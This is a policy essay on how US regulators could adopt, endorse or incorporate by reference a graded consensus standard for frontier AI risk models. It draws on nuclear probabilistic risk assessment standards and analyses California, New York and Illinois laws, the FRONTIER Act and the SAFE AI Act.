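# How regulators could give legal force to a consensus AI risk-model standard

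## Risk models, graded standards and degrees of legal force

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) increasingly publish estimates of how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe. A risk model is a structured estimate of this kind that sets out the steps leading to a harm, how likely each step is, and how severe the harm would be. There is no agreed standard for how good these estimates must be. The nuclear power industry has had a standard for its risk models since 2002, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on it when deciding what plant operators may change. If AI developers, their critics and government scientists agreed on a similar standard, a legislature or regulator would still have to choose how much legal weight to give it. That choice would determine who has to prove what when a developer departs from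 the standard.

### A chain of steps with a number on each

Take criminal groups that want to black out a city. A simple risk model of the part an AI model might play could have four entries. Two groups a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the AI model's safeguards and obtaining useful help. A group with that help has a 5% chance of breaking into the grid's control systems, and a break-in has a 10% chance of causing an outage that costs more than a billion dollars. The product is

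2 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001 outages a year,

or one in a thousand years. If the same groups would have broken in 1% of the time without help, 0.0002 of that figure would have happened anyway, and the AI model adds 0.0008.

These numbers are invented, and errors in them multiply. If all three percentages are three times too low, the result is 27 times too low. Because records of such events are scarce or missing, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. It also recommends that assessors write down the assumptions behind each estimate, because a wrong assumption about how a system behaves can invalidate the whole assessment.

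The starting point is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's method of modelling risk. Analysts begin with events that could disturb a reactor, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. They follow the equipment failures and human errors that could come next, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end badly. The two most important results are core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency of radioactive releases big and early enough to threaten the health of people outside the plant. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, traces the industry's interest in PRA to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which regulators required every existing US plant to examine its own risks. Analysts soon learned that they needed data on how often pumps and valves fail, as well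 as diagrams of what could go wrong.

### What makes a standard a consensus standard

A consensus standard is a technical standard from a body with balanced membership, open procedures and a process for resolving objections. The nuclear example is the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), written by a joint committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The public could comment on the draft. Outsiders can attend the committee's meetings and propose changes at any time, and anyone aggrieved by one of its interpretations can appeal. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits such procedures, approved the current edition in February 2024.

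The committee is only relatively balanced. Its 2024 roster includes national laboratories, universities and one member of the NRC's staff, but most of the members work for utilities, reactor makers or firms that serve them. A committee for AI risk models would probably also tend to draw its members from industry, since many of the people who know how to build such models work for AI developers.

None of this makes the standard law, because ASME and ANS are private societies and cannot oblige a utility to do anything. They also warn readers not to take the participation of federal staff as government endorsement. Legal force has to come from a statute, regulation, permit, contract or court. The procedure still gives a regulator a reason to take the content seriously, because people with competing interests have already argued over it.

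AI has no comparable consensus standard for risk models. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a framework and a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can use today, but these are one research centre's proposal.

### Requirements at more than one level

The nuclear standard also has graded requirements, set at more than one level so that a more consequential decision needs a better risk model. Its basic unit is the supporting requirement, a numbered, checkable instruction that tells the analyst what to do and leaves the method open. Many supporting requirements have different wording for different levels, which the standard calls capability categories. The clearest account of these categories is in a companion document, ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015), which covers what happens after a reactor core starts to melt. The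 societies issued it for trial use and, according to ANS, substantially revised it in 2024. The trial version distinguished three categories by three attributes.

| Attribute | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and detail | Enough to identify what contributes to the significant accident sequences, with no credit for repairs after core damage begins | Enough to identify what contributes to the significant sequences | Enough to identify what contributes to all sequences |
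| Plant-specific data | Generic data will do, except for the plant's unique features | The plant's own data for significant sequences | The plant's own data for all sequences |
| Realism | Bounding or conservative estimates | Realistic estimates for significant sequences | Realistic estimates for all sequences |

In the NRC's shorthand, Category I is "less detailed, more generic" and Category II is "state-of-practice".

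Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, lists the NRC's position on each requirement of the 2009 edition. One of these, QU-A3, illustrates how this works in detail. It concerns the model's main result, the core damage frequency (CDF). In the NRC's wording, a Category I analyst must "ESTIMATE the point estimate CDF", which means calculating it from a single best value for each failure. A Category II analyst must "ESTIMATE the mean CDF" and take account of the "state-of-knowledge" correlation between event probabilities.

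The difference sounds pedantic and can be large. The correlation matters, as the NRC explains in its guidance on uncertainty, when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more failures. Suppose that a safety function fails only if two identical valves both fail, and that the analysts think each valve's failure probability is either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal odds. The mean is 0.01, so the point estimate for losing both valves is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if the true figure is 0.019 for one valve, it is 0.019 for the other as well. The mean probability of losing both is therefore (0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181, nearly twice as high. In general, for a shared uncertain probability *p*,

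E[*p*²] = E[*p*]² + Var(*p*),

and the point estimate leaves out the variance. The AI example above has the same weakness. One judgement about how capable the AI model is could feed both the chance that a group obtains useful help and the chance that it then breaks in, in which case the two errors move together.

The requirements for estimating failure rates are graded in a similar way. Under the general scheme, Category I analysts can mostly use generic data, which pool experience from many plants. For Categories II and III, the NRC words requirement DA-D1 as "USE a Bayes update process", which combines generic data with the plant's own record. In EPRI's description, analysts start with an estimate from the generic data and revise it using the plant's failures and running hours. If the generic evidence is equivalent to one failure in 100,000 hours, and the plant's pumps have run for 50,000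 hours without a failure, the new estimate is one failure in 150,000 hours.

Reviewers assign categories requirement by requirement, so the same PRA can reach Category II on one requirement, reach Category I on another, and fail a third. What an operator needs from a PRA depends on the decision it supports. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a web page on PRA quality, explains that a request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer may involve only part of the PRA, while a plan to sort a plant's equipment by its importance to safety may involve all of it. NRC staff expect Category II to be adequate for most applications. The regulator therefore decides which of the standard's levels is good enough for each decision, and someone would have to do the same for an AI standard with levels.

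A higher category does not mean a more pessimistic model. ASME/ANS give the example of hydrogen, which forms when the metal cladding of the fuel reacts in an accident. An analyst might assume the worst case, that all the cladding reacts, but also assume that the gas spreads evenly through the containment building, which could make the mixture too thin to burn. A more detailed model might show pockets dense enough to threaten the building if they ignite. An AI developer who defends a rough risk model as "conservative" could miss a danger in the same way.

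ASME/ANS removed Category III from the main standard in 2022, leaving two categories. They reasoned that Category II already provides for refined and realistic analysis of whatever matters most to risk, and that anything beyond this, though not discouraged, does not belong in a standard of minimum requirements. The 2024 edition made only minimal changes (ANS, 2024) and did not restore Category III. In March 2025 the regulator, the NRC, was still planning the guidance that would endorse the 2022 edition, and its existing guidance was based on the 2009 edition, which had all three categories. Anyone who gives a standard legal force therefore has to specify which edition applies.

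Two features of the nuclear standard would not carry over easily to AI. ASME/ANS explicitly exclude sabotage, terrorism and other deliberate threats, whereas the blackout example begins with someone who intends harm. The nuclear approach also relies on operating experience. When a new reactor design has none, NRC staff tell applicants to use generic data and general industry practice and to document their assumptions, according to guidance on the Sandia National Laboratories website. A newly trained AI model is in much the same position, but with less generic data to draw on.

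### From voluntary to binding

If a standard for AI risk models existed, it could include a requirement based on QU-A3. A developer could multiply single best guesses for minor decisions, but for the release of its most capable model it would have to carry the uncertainty through the calculation and report a mean. A developer that relied on best guesses alone for such a release would not meet the requirement.

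If the standard is purely voluntary, a developer that departs from it does not have to explain why, and no one bears a burden of proof. But if the developer has told customers or investors that it follows the standard, someone who complains of deception has to prove that the statement was misleading. That dispute is about the statement, and it can arise even if the developer's risk model is good.

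A standard gains some legal weight when courts treat it as evidence of good practice. If people harmed by an AI system sue for negligence, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. They can use the standard to show what careful developers do, and the developer can reply that its own method was reasonable. Neither departing from the standard nor following it normally decides the case by itself. Because these suits come after the harm, they are a poor way to get a risk model examined before release.

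The next degree is acceptance by a regulator. A binding rule already sets a general requirement, such as that a developer must have an adequate risk assessment, and the regulator announces that it accepts the standard as one way to comply. The NRC does this in Regulatory Guide 1.200, with exceptions where its staff disagree with the text. Departing from the standard breaks no rule, but the developer then has to persuade the regulator that its best guesses are adequate for the decision at hand. A developer that follows the standard can expect a lighter review. The NRC's staff, for example, concentrate on key assumptions and on the concerns of peer reviewers (qualified people who did not build the model but examine it against the standard), and spend less time on the rest, though they can still ask for more.

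That allocation of the burden assumes that the developer needs permission, as nuclear operators do. If an AI law lets developers release without permission and is enforced only afterward, the agency will normally have to prove a breach of the underlying rule, and the departure from an accepted standard will be only part of its evidence. The same endorsement could therefore have much less legal force under such a law than in nuclear regulation.

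The law can also presume that a developer meeting the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, as it does for harmonised standards in the European Union. A developer that departs from the standard has to show by other means that its risk model satisfies the law, much as it would under regulatory acceptance. But if a regulator finds a compliant developer's risk model inadequate, it now has to show why meeting the standard was not enough, whereas under regulatory acceptance it could simply ask for more.

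The standard has the most legal force when it is binding. The agency then has to prove only that the requirement applied and that the developer did not meet it. The violation stands whether or not the best guesses gave the right answer, though that may affect the penalty. The developer can rely on an exemption or an approved alternative if the rule allows one, but must justify it.

More legal force does not by itself produce stricter review. If a law grants a presumption of conformity to anyone who "meets the standard" without naming a level, the developer in the example could satisfy the lower level, claim the presumption and release its most capable model based on best guesses. A binding rule that named no level would have the same problem. The legal text, or a regulator with the power to decide, has to specify which level each kind of decision requires. For AI, regulators could write a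 consensus standard into a binding rule, endorse it with exceptions, or grant a presumption of conformity to those who meet it. Which of these routes would best tie decisions to levels is an open question.

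## Finding the legal power: frontier AI laws in the United States

Whichever route a regulator takes, the standard needs a legal duty to attach to. The NRC can insist on a good PRA because a plant operator that wants to change something important usually needs the NRC's permission. A US regulator of AI would need four powers to do something similar:

- A duty on developers to assess catastrophic risk. Without it, a developer could avoid a demanding standard by having no risk model at all.
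- Authority to make rules or issue guidance on how good the assessment must be. Someone has to adopt the standard, choose the edition and match its levels to decisions.
- Access to the unredacted risk model. A published version may leave out the numbers and assumptions that a reviewer most needs to check.
- A consequence when the risk model falls short, such as a fine, an order to redo the work or a bar on release.

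No enacted US law appears to supply all four. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (amended before it took effect) and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Its main bill is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety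 Legislation* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Duty to assess risk | Power to set quality | Unredacted access | Consequence of a poor risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Indirect, through a published framework | None | Developer keeps the unredacted text; no routine inspection | Fines for breaking its own framework, not for poor quality |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much as in California | A new office can make rules, within a disclosure law | No known routine inspection | Fines for breaching the act |
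| SB 315, Illinois | Framework, plus annual outside audits from 2028 | None known | Outside auditors | None known for poor quality alone |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, with the most scrutiny for the largest developers | Yes, for frameworks and outside assessments | Yes, for the largest developers | Fines for procedural breaches, emergency orders for imminent risk |
| SAFE AI Act, as announced | Safety frameworks | No rule-maker named | Outside checks, terms not given | Civil penalties and emergency powers |

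### Describing a standard and meeting one

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A consensus standard for AI risk models would fall within that clause.

But the developer only has to describe its approach. It could satisfy the clause by truthfully writing that it has studied the standard, follows the lower level for cyberattacks and prefers its own method for biological weapons. If it instead had to meet the standard, a reviewer could compare its calculation with a requirement such as QU-A3 and find the calculation deficient.

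The clause still has some force because SB 53 also requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a framework promises a mean estimate of risk before every major release and the developer then relies on best guesses, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. In effect, the developer has made the standard binding on itself. But it can remove the obligation by changing the framework and publishing the new version with its reasons, and a careful lawyer would probably advise it to promise less in the first place.

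No California agency can make up for this by setting a minimum. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but it cannot make rules on how good those assessments must be.

New York's amended RAISE Act comes a little closer to letting a regulator give a standard legal force. It borrows heavily from California's law but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. An ambitious office might try to specify what a risk assessment must contain. Developers could argue that a law about disclosure does not authorise rules about quality, and nobody has yet tested that argument.

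Illinois requires annual outside audits from 2028 and refers to auditing standards. Those standards cover how auditors stay independent, gather enough evidence and report their findings, not how developers should model risk. Suppose a developer's framework calls for multiplying three best guesses. An auditor checking compliance with that framework can confirm that the developer multiplied them, follow every auditing standard and sign the report. To object that best guesses were not good enough, the auditor would need a separate standard for the risk model itself.

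### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further, at least for the biggest companies. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Large developers must publish a framework and pay for an annual audit of their compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending is "very large" and must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the government.

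These tiers grade requirements by the size of the company rather than by the decision at stake. Under the bill alone, a very large developer would face the same duties for a routine release as for its most dangerous one, while a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not be subject to the IVO. The regulator could not easily correct this, because the bill allows it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. That is odd, since the bill also directs the regulator to account for changes in training costs.

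A risk model for this bill would have to use the bill's definition of catastrophe, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The blackout example would need changes. An outage that cost shops and factories more than $1 billion in sales might not qualify, because lost sales are not obviously lost property. The definition also covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", so the added risk of 0.0008 outages a year is more relevant than the total of 0.001.

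IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This test is the best reason in the bill to build a quantitative risk model, and whether a developer passes can depend on how the analyst handles uncertainty.

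Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. Analysts think the yearly probability of the disaster is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, with equal odds. One analyst settles on 1 in 10,000 as a sensible middle value, which gives

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The model passes. Another analyst calculates the mean, (0.00001 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.000505, which gives

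0.000505 × $10 trillion = $5.05 billion a year.

Now it fails. A standard that required the mean, as QU-A3 does for Category II, would settle which analyst had done the job properly.

A standard for risk models, however, would help with only the risk side of the comparison. The bill does not explain how to value benefits, or whether the people exposed to the risk need to share in them. Developers know the most about their own products, but they have an interest in forecasting large benefits. The bill also sets no limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful AI model could pass the test however dangerous it was. An agency that wanted a fixed limit would have to find authority for it elsewhere.

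### Licensing the assessors

The bill would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write the rules. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and issue rules on IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments. The rules for assessments would have to take into account "relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

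These two sets of requirements apply to different people. A framework is the developer's own protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In the bill, an assessment is the IVO's review of whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate. In nuclear terms, the framework requirements would govern the people who build the PRA, and the assessment requirements would govern the peer reviewers.

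The IVOs would supply most of the assessment criteria. Each licence applicant submits a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, how it will keep them up to date, and its assessors' qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

Evaluation of AI models is changing quickly, and several competing IVOs may discover better methods sooner than a committee would. But two licensed IVOs could disagree about what a good risk model contains. One might accept a point estimate where the other insisted on a mean. Since each developer hires its own IVO, it could look for the less demanding one.

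The threat of losing its licence, however, gives an IVO a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The penalty is strong, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could approve weak risk models for years before anything showed that they were wrong.

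Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines or recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If the Under Secretary recommended a consensus standard, following it would therefore help protect the IVO in court, which is a good reason to choose the recommended level carefully.

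### Seeing the risk model, and acting on it

The access provisions are one of the better parts of the FRONTIER Act. A very large developer has to give its IVO timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials, which should include the developer's risk model if the IVO relied on it. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO has to report any material limit on its access.

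The government gets less information about a developer that is merely large. It receives unredacted copies of the documents the developer publishes in redacted form, but the bill gives it no general right to see the calculations behind them.

The weakest part is what happens after a bad review. If an IVO finds a developer's risk model inadequate and recommends rebuilding it, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion on its response.

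The bill provides no automatic penalty for a negative opinion. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not retaining an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misrepresenting something material. It does not expressly require the developer to achieve acceptable mitigation or carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary can order another assessment and must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the list of finable violations does not mention those rules. A developer could therefore complete every procedural step, keep its inadequate risk model and still release the AI model.

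The Secretary of Commerce has a much stronger power for emergencies. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", they can suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and is renewable. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison.

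This is a poor tool for enforcing the quality of risk models, because a careless calculation does not prove that disaster is imminent. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, without giving a probability. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, even though the developer's own risk model should have supplied that evidence.

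### Where a consensus standard would fit

A standard would fit best in this bill's minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework must already cover how the developer decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally, so a rule could set the level of risk model needed for each decision. It could require the higher level before the first release of a more capable model and accept the lower level for a limited internal trial.

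The minimum requirements for assessments would then require every IVO to check the risk model against the same level. IVOs could still compete on how they test AI models, but would no longer each decide what counts as an acceptable estimate of risk. Putting the standard only in the assessment rules would be less effective, because reviewers would be applying a standard that the developer had no clear duty to meet.

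Even if the Under Secretary did nothing, a standard could take effect through the licences. An applicant could write the standard into its plan, and a serious failure to follow the plan is a ground for revoking the licence. This would give the standard real force over that IVO, but a competitor with a laxer plan could still ignore it.

A risk-model standard could also gain legal force through the emergency powers. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to a finding of imminent risk, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. Those methods could include the standard, which would make emergency decisions more consistent, though a provisional order can come before any such assessment.

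Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". By contrast, this clause would do the least to give a standard legal force, although it looks the most like an invitation to use one. Like California's clause, it requires developers to describe what they do.

A revision of the bill should also fix a small drafting problem. Fines for a bad framework apply to violations of section 4, which lists what a framework must contain but does not mention the Under Secretary's minimum requirements in section 3. A developer could therefore argue that departing from a standard in the Under Secretary's rules carries no fine. An undated *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. A court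 might well read the bill that way, but a cross-reference would remove the doubt.

The 180-day timetable is a bigger obstacle, because a committee is unlikely to write, debate and agree on a graded standard for AI risk models in that time. The first rules would have to omit such a standard, but the Under Secretary could add it later through the bill's yearly review of the framework requirements, after the usual public notice and comment.

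It is also unclear who would do the technical work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An earlier draft gave broadly the same responsibilities to the director of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the July bill does not mention. An official endorsing a standard with exceptions needs staff who can find its mistakes, and the bill does little to provide them.

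### The November proposals

The July text may change. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an updated section-by-section summary of the bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases. For giving a standard legal force, the changes to look for are a duty to achieve acceptable mitigation, a penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendations, and a link between the minimum requirements and the fines.

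Jacobs, a California Democrat, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check it.

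That sounds closer to nuclear practice than the FRONTIER Act does, because it would put the burden on the developer before release. Whether it would do so in law depends on who writes the rules, what the outside reviewers can see and whether a developer that fails the check has to wait. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs left these details out of its announcement. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. The draft is open for comments, so the wording can still change before introduction.

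### Who would be allowed to adopt a standard

The bills also differ on whether states could adopt a standard for themselves. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

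If this became law, the decision to adopt a standard would rest almost entirely with the Under Secretary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over violations, but only to enforce federal requirements. A state might try to require good risk models without requiring disclosure or an outside audit, since the clause does not plainly forbid that, but it would then find it very hard to check compliance.

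Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, a consensus standard could serve as evidence even if no rule cited it, as in a negligence suit. The power to block a release would supply much of the consequence that the House bill lacks.

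Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor, which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also ask for a federal floor, with binding standards set by the government. With a floor, California could require the higher level of a standard while the federal rule required only the lower one. Developers would have to meet different requirements, but a weak federal choice would not determine the level required across the whole country.

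Even the FRONTIER Act would leave states one useful option, which is to set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy. A state could refuse to buy from a developer whose risk model did not meet the standard.

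## Writing the standard into a binding rule

An agency with rulemaking power, which the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary, could make an AI risk-model standard binding in a single sentence. The rule would name the document, its publisher and its edition, and require developers to meet it. US lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The cited text then has the same force as if the agency had printed it in full in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' permanent rules.

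### From committee document to regulation

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which private committees write, instead of inventing their own, unless using them would conflict with the law or be impractical. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply this preference in Circular A-119. Under the circular, a consensus standard can count as impractical if it would meet the agency's needs less effectively than something else (OMB, 2016). An agency could therefore reject an AI standard that required too little of developers.

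The circular also lets agencies use private standards that do not precisely follow the consensus process, and mentions emerging technologies as an area where they might want to do so. This could matter for AI, because the first usable document may come from a research centre or a group of developers. But the agency would then face objections during the rulemaking that a balanced committee would have dealt with years earlier.

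After choosing a standard, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, and responds to the significant comments when it issues the final rule. The comment period gives people who had no seat on the committee a second chance to argue that a requirement is too weak, or that the higher level costs more than it is worth. If the agency disagrees, it has to give reasons.

The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's daily journal of rules and notices, must also approve the incorporation. It needs a copy of the standard, and the law requires the text to be "reasonably available" to the class of people it affects. The office does not judge whether the standard is technically sound. Since its *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) took effect, agencies have also had to summarise the standard in the introduction to the rule and discuss how people can obtain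 it.

The approval covers only one edition of the standard, because the office's regulations (1 CFR part 51) exclude later amendments. If the committee corrects a mistake the day after the final rule is published, the uncorrected version remains the law until the agency changes the rule.

### Adopting a standard with changes

An agency can incorporate a standard without accepting everything in it. In nuclear regulation, for example, the NRC adopts ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code through 10 CFR 50.55a. The code covers the design, construction and inspection of equipment such as reactor vessels and pipes. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the code's provisions become "legally-binding NRC requirements" when incorporated, subject to any conditions in the regulation.

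NRC staff sit on ASME's committees but do not always agree with what the committees approve. If the agency has a significant concern about a provision, it attaches a condition. It may use a condition to set stricter safety requirements than ASME's, or to excuse operators from provisions that research or experience has shown to be unnecessarily conservative. Since 1999, the NRC's commissioners have required the staff to identify each part of a standard that they do not adopt and justify leaving it out.

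An AI regulator could use conditions in the same way. If a committee with many industry members wrote a standard that let developers ignore any sequence of events less likely than one in 10,000 a year, the regulator could adopt the standard without that exemption. For a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, the exemption could leave out an expected loss of almost $1 billion a year.

An agency can make one sentence of a clause binding and leave the rest as advice. IEEE 603-2018, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), has a clause on common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several pieces of equipment meant to back each other up. In a 2025 proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats as binding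 only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address such failures. The rest describes how they might do so, and the NRC treats it as guidance because its own policy also permits other methods.

This division would suit AI risk models. A rule could require developers to account for any judgement that affects more than one step, and leave them to choose the statistical technique. The rule should also specify where the binding text ends. IEEE 603 refers to several other industry standards, and the NRC's proposal states that these do not become mandatory. A standard for AI risk models would probably refer to others on security testing or the use of expert judgement. Without a similar statement, developers could spend a lot of time arguing about which were law.

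The nuclear regulation also incorporates documents that the NRC itself wrote. ASME publishes "code cases", which are alternatives to particular provisions of its codes. The NRC lists the ones it accepts in three regulatory guides and incorporates the guides into 50.55a. A plant operator can then choose to use a listed code case instead of the ordinary provision. The NRC does not incorporate a fourth guide, which lists code cases it has not approved for general use.

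### Three years behind

The most obvious difficulty with incorporation is that it is slow. ASME published the 2021 edition of its boiler code in July 2021. The NRC (2024) rule that adopted it took effect on 30 September 2024, more than three years later. ASME issues a new edition every odd-numbered year, so the 2023 edition was already out by then.

The NRC did not propose to adopt the 2023 edition until February 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 20 January 2027 as the planned date of the final rule. By then, ASME's next edition will be more than a year old.

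This is mostly an inconvenience for pressure vessels, because new editions do not significantly change the code's approach. It would be more serious for AI, because a developer might release several generations of models in three years, and some of them could create risks the committee had not considered.

An old edition of a standard can omit important requirements, as IEEE 603 shows. In December 2025, applicants for new reactors still had to meet the 1991 edition, which does not contain the clause on common-cause failure. This gap is significant for digital control systems because the same software error can be present in every backup. The NRC addressed such failures in a separate policy, but anyone who read only the binding standard would have missed it. The agency planned to issue the final rule adopting the 2018 edition on 30 October 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

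An agency can move faster by issuing a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The NRC (2024) announced in a code-case rule that it would use this procedure for code cases that need no conditions and are unlikely to be controversial. On 26 September 2025, it published the first such rule since that announcement (NRC, 2025), and the rule took effect four months later, on 26 January 2026 (NRC, 2026).

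Four months would be quick enough for many corrections to an AI standard. But the fast procedure would be hardest to use for the most important updates. A change to the level of risk model developers need before a major release would almost certainly draw objections, from developers if it was stricter and from their critics if it was looser.

Circular A-119 tells agencies to keep incorporated standards up to date, but the delays at the NRC happened under that policy, so a general instruction is not enough. Incorporating only the parts of a standard that age slowly would help more. For example, regulators could incorporate a requirement to report the mean risk, which will probably still make sense in ten years, and leave out a list of tests for measuring how well a model can hack, which may be useless within a year.

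### Adopting editions that do not exist yet

A federal agency cannot avoid the delay by incorporating "the current edition" of a standard by reference, because each incorporation is limited to one edition. Congress could try to require developers to meet the current edition by statute, but then a private committee could change developers' legal duties by vote.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court objected partly because the law gave private parties power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. A committee on AI risk models could face the same objection. If employees of the largest developers held many of the seats, they could vote for expensive requirements that would hurt smaller competitors, or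 weaken a requirement that would complicate their own next release.

Some uses of private expertise avoid this problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company prepares the financial projections, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final decision. A rule that names one edition of a standard is also legally secure, because officials have considered that text and chosen to adopt it. Adopting later editions automatically is riskier, though it has precedents. Federal drug law has long relied on the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a privately published book of standards for medicines that its publisher keeps revising.

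A compromise for AI would be to make later editions optional. The rule would require one named edition and let a developer use a newer one once the agency had accepted it in writing. Developers could then benefit from better methods without waiting for a new rule, and public officials would still control the law. But a stricter edition would bind nobody until the agency completed the full rulemaking procedure, and developers would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

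### Paying to read the law

Many standards bodies fund their work by selling their standards. When a regulation incorporates one, people may have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires.

In 2012, the Office of the Federal Register asked for comments on a petition to make free online access a condition of incorporation. It rejected the idea in its 2014 rule, reasoning that Congress had not given it that power, that incorporation did not end a standard's copyright, and that agencies might have to write standards themselves if private bodies refused to give theirs away. Opponents replied that law should be free to read, and one warned of the evils of "secret law".

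The office also declined to define the "class of persons affected", and suggested that it might include only those who have to comply. That would be a poor reading for AI. Developers could easily afford a copy of the standard, but outside researchers who want to check a published risk model against it should be able to afford one too. The people whom a catastrophe would harm are also affected, in any ordinary sense of the word.

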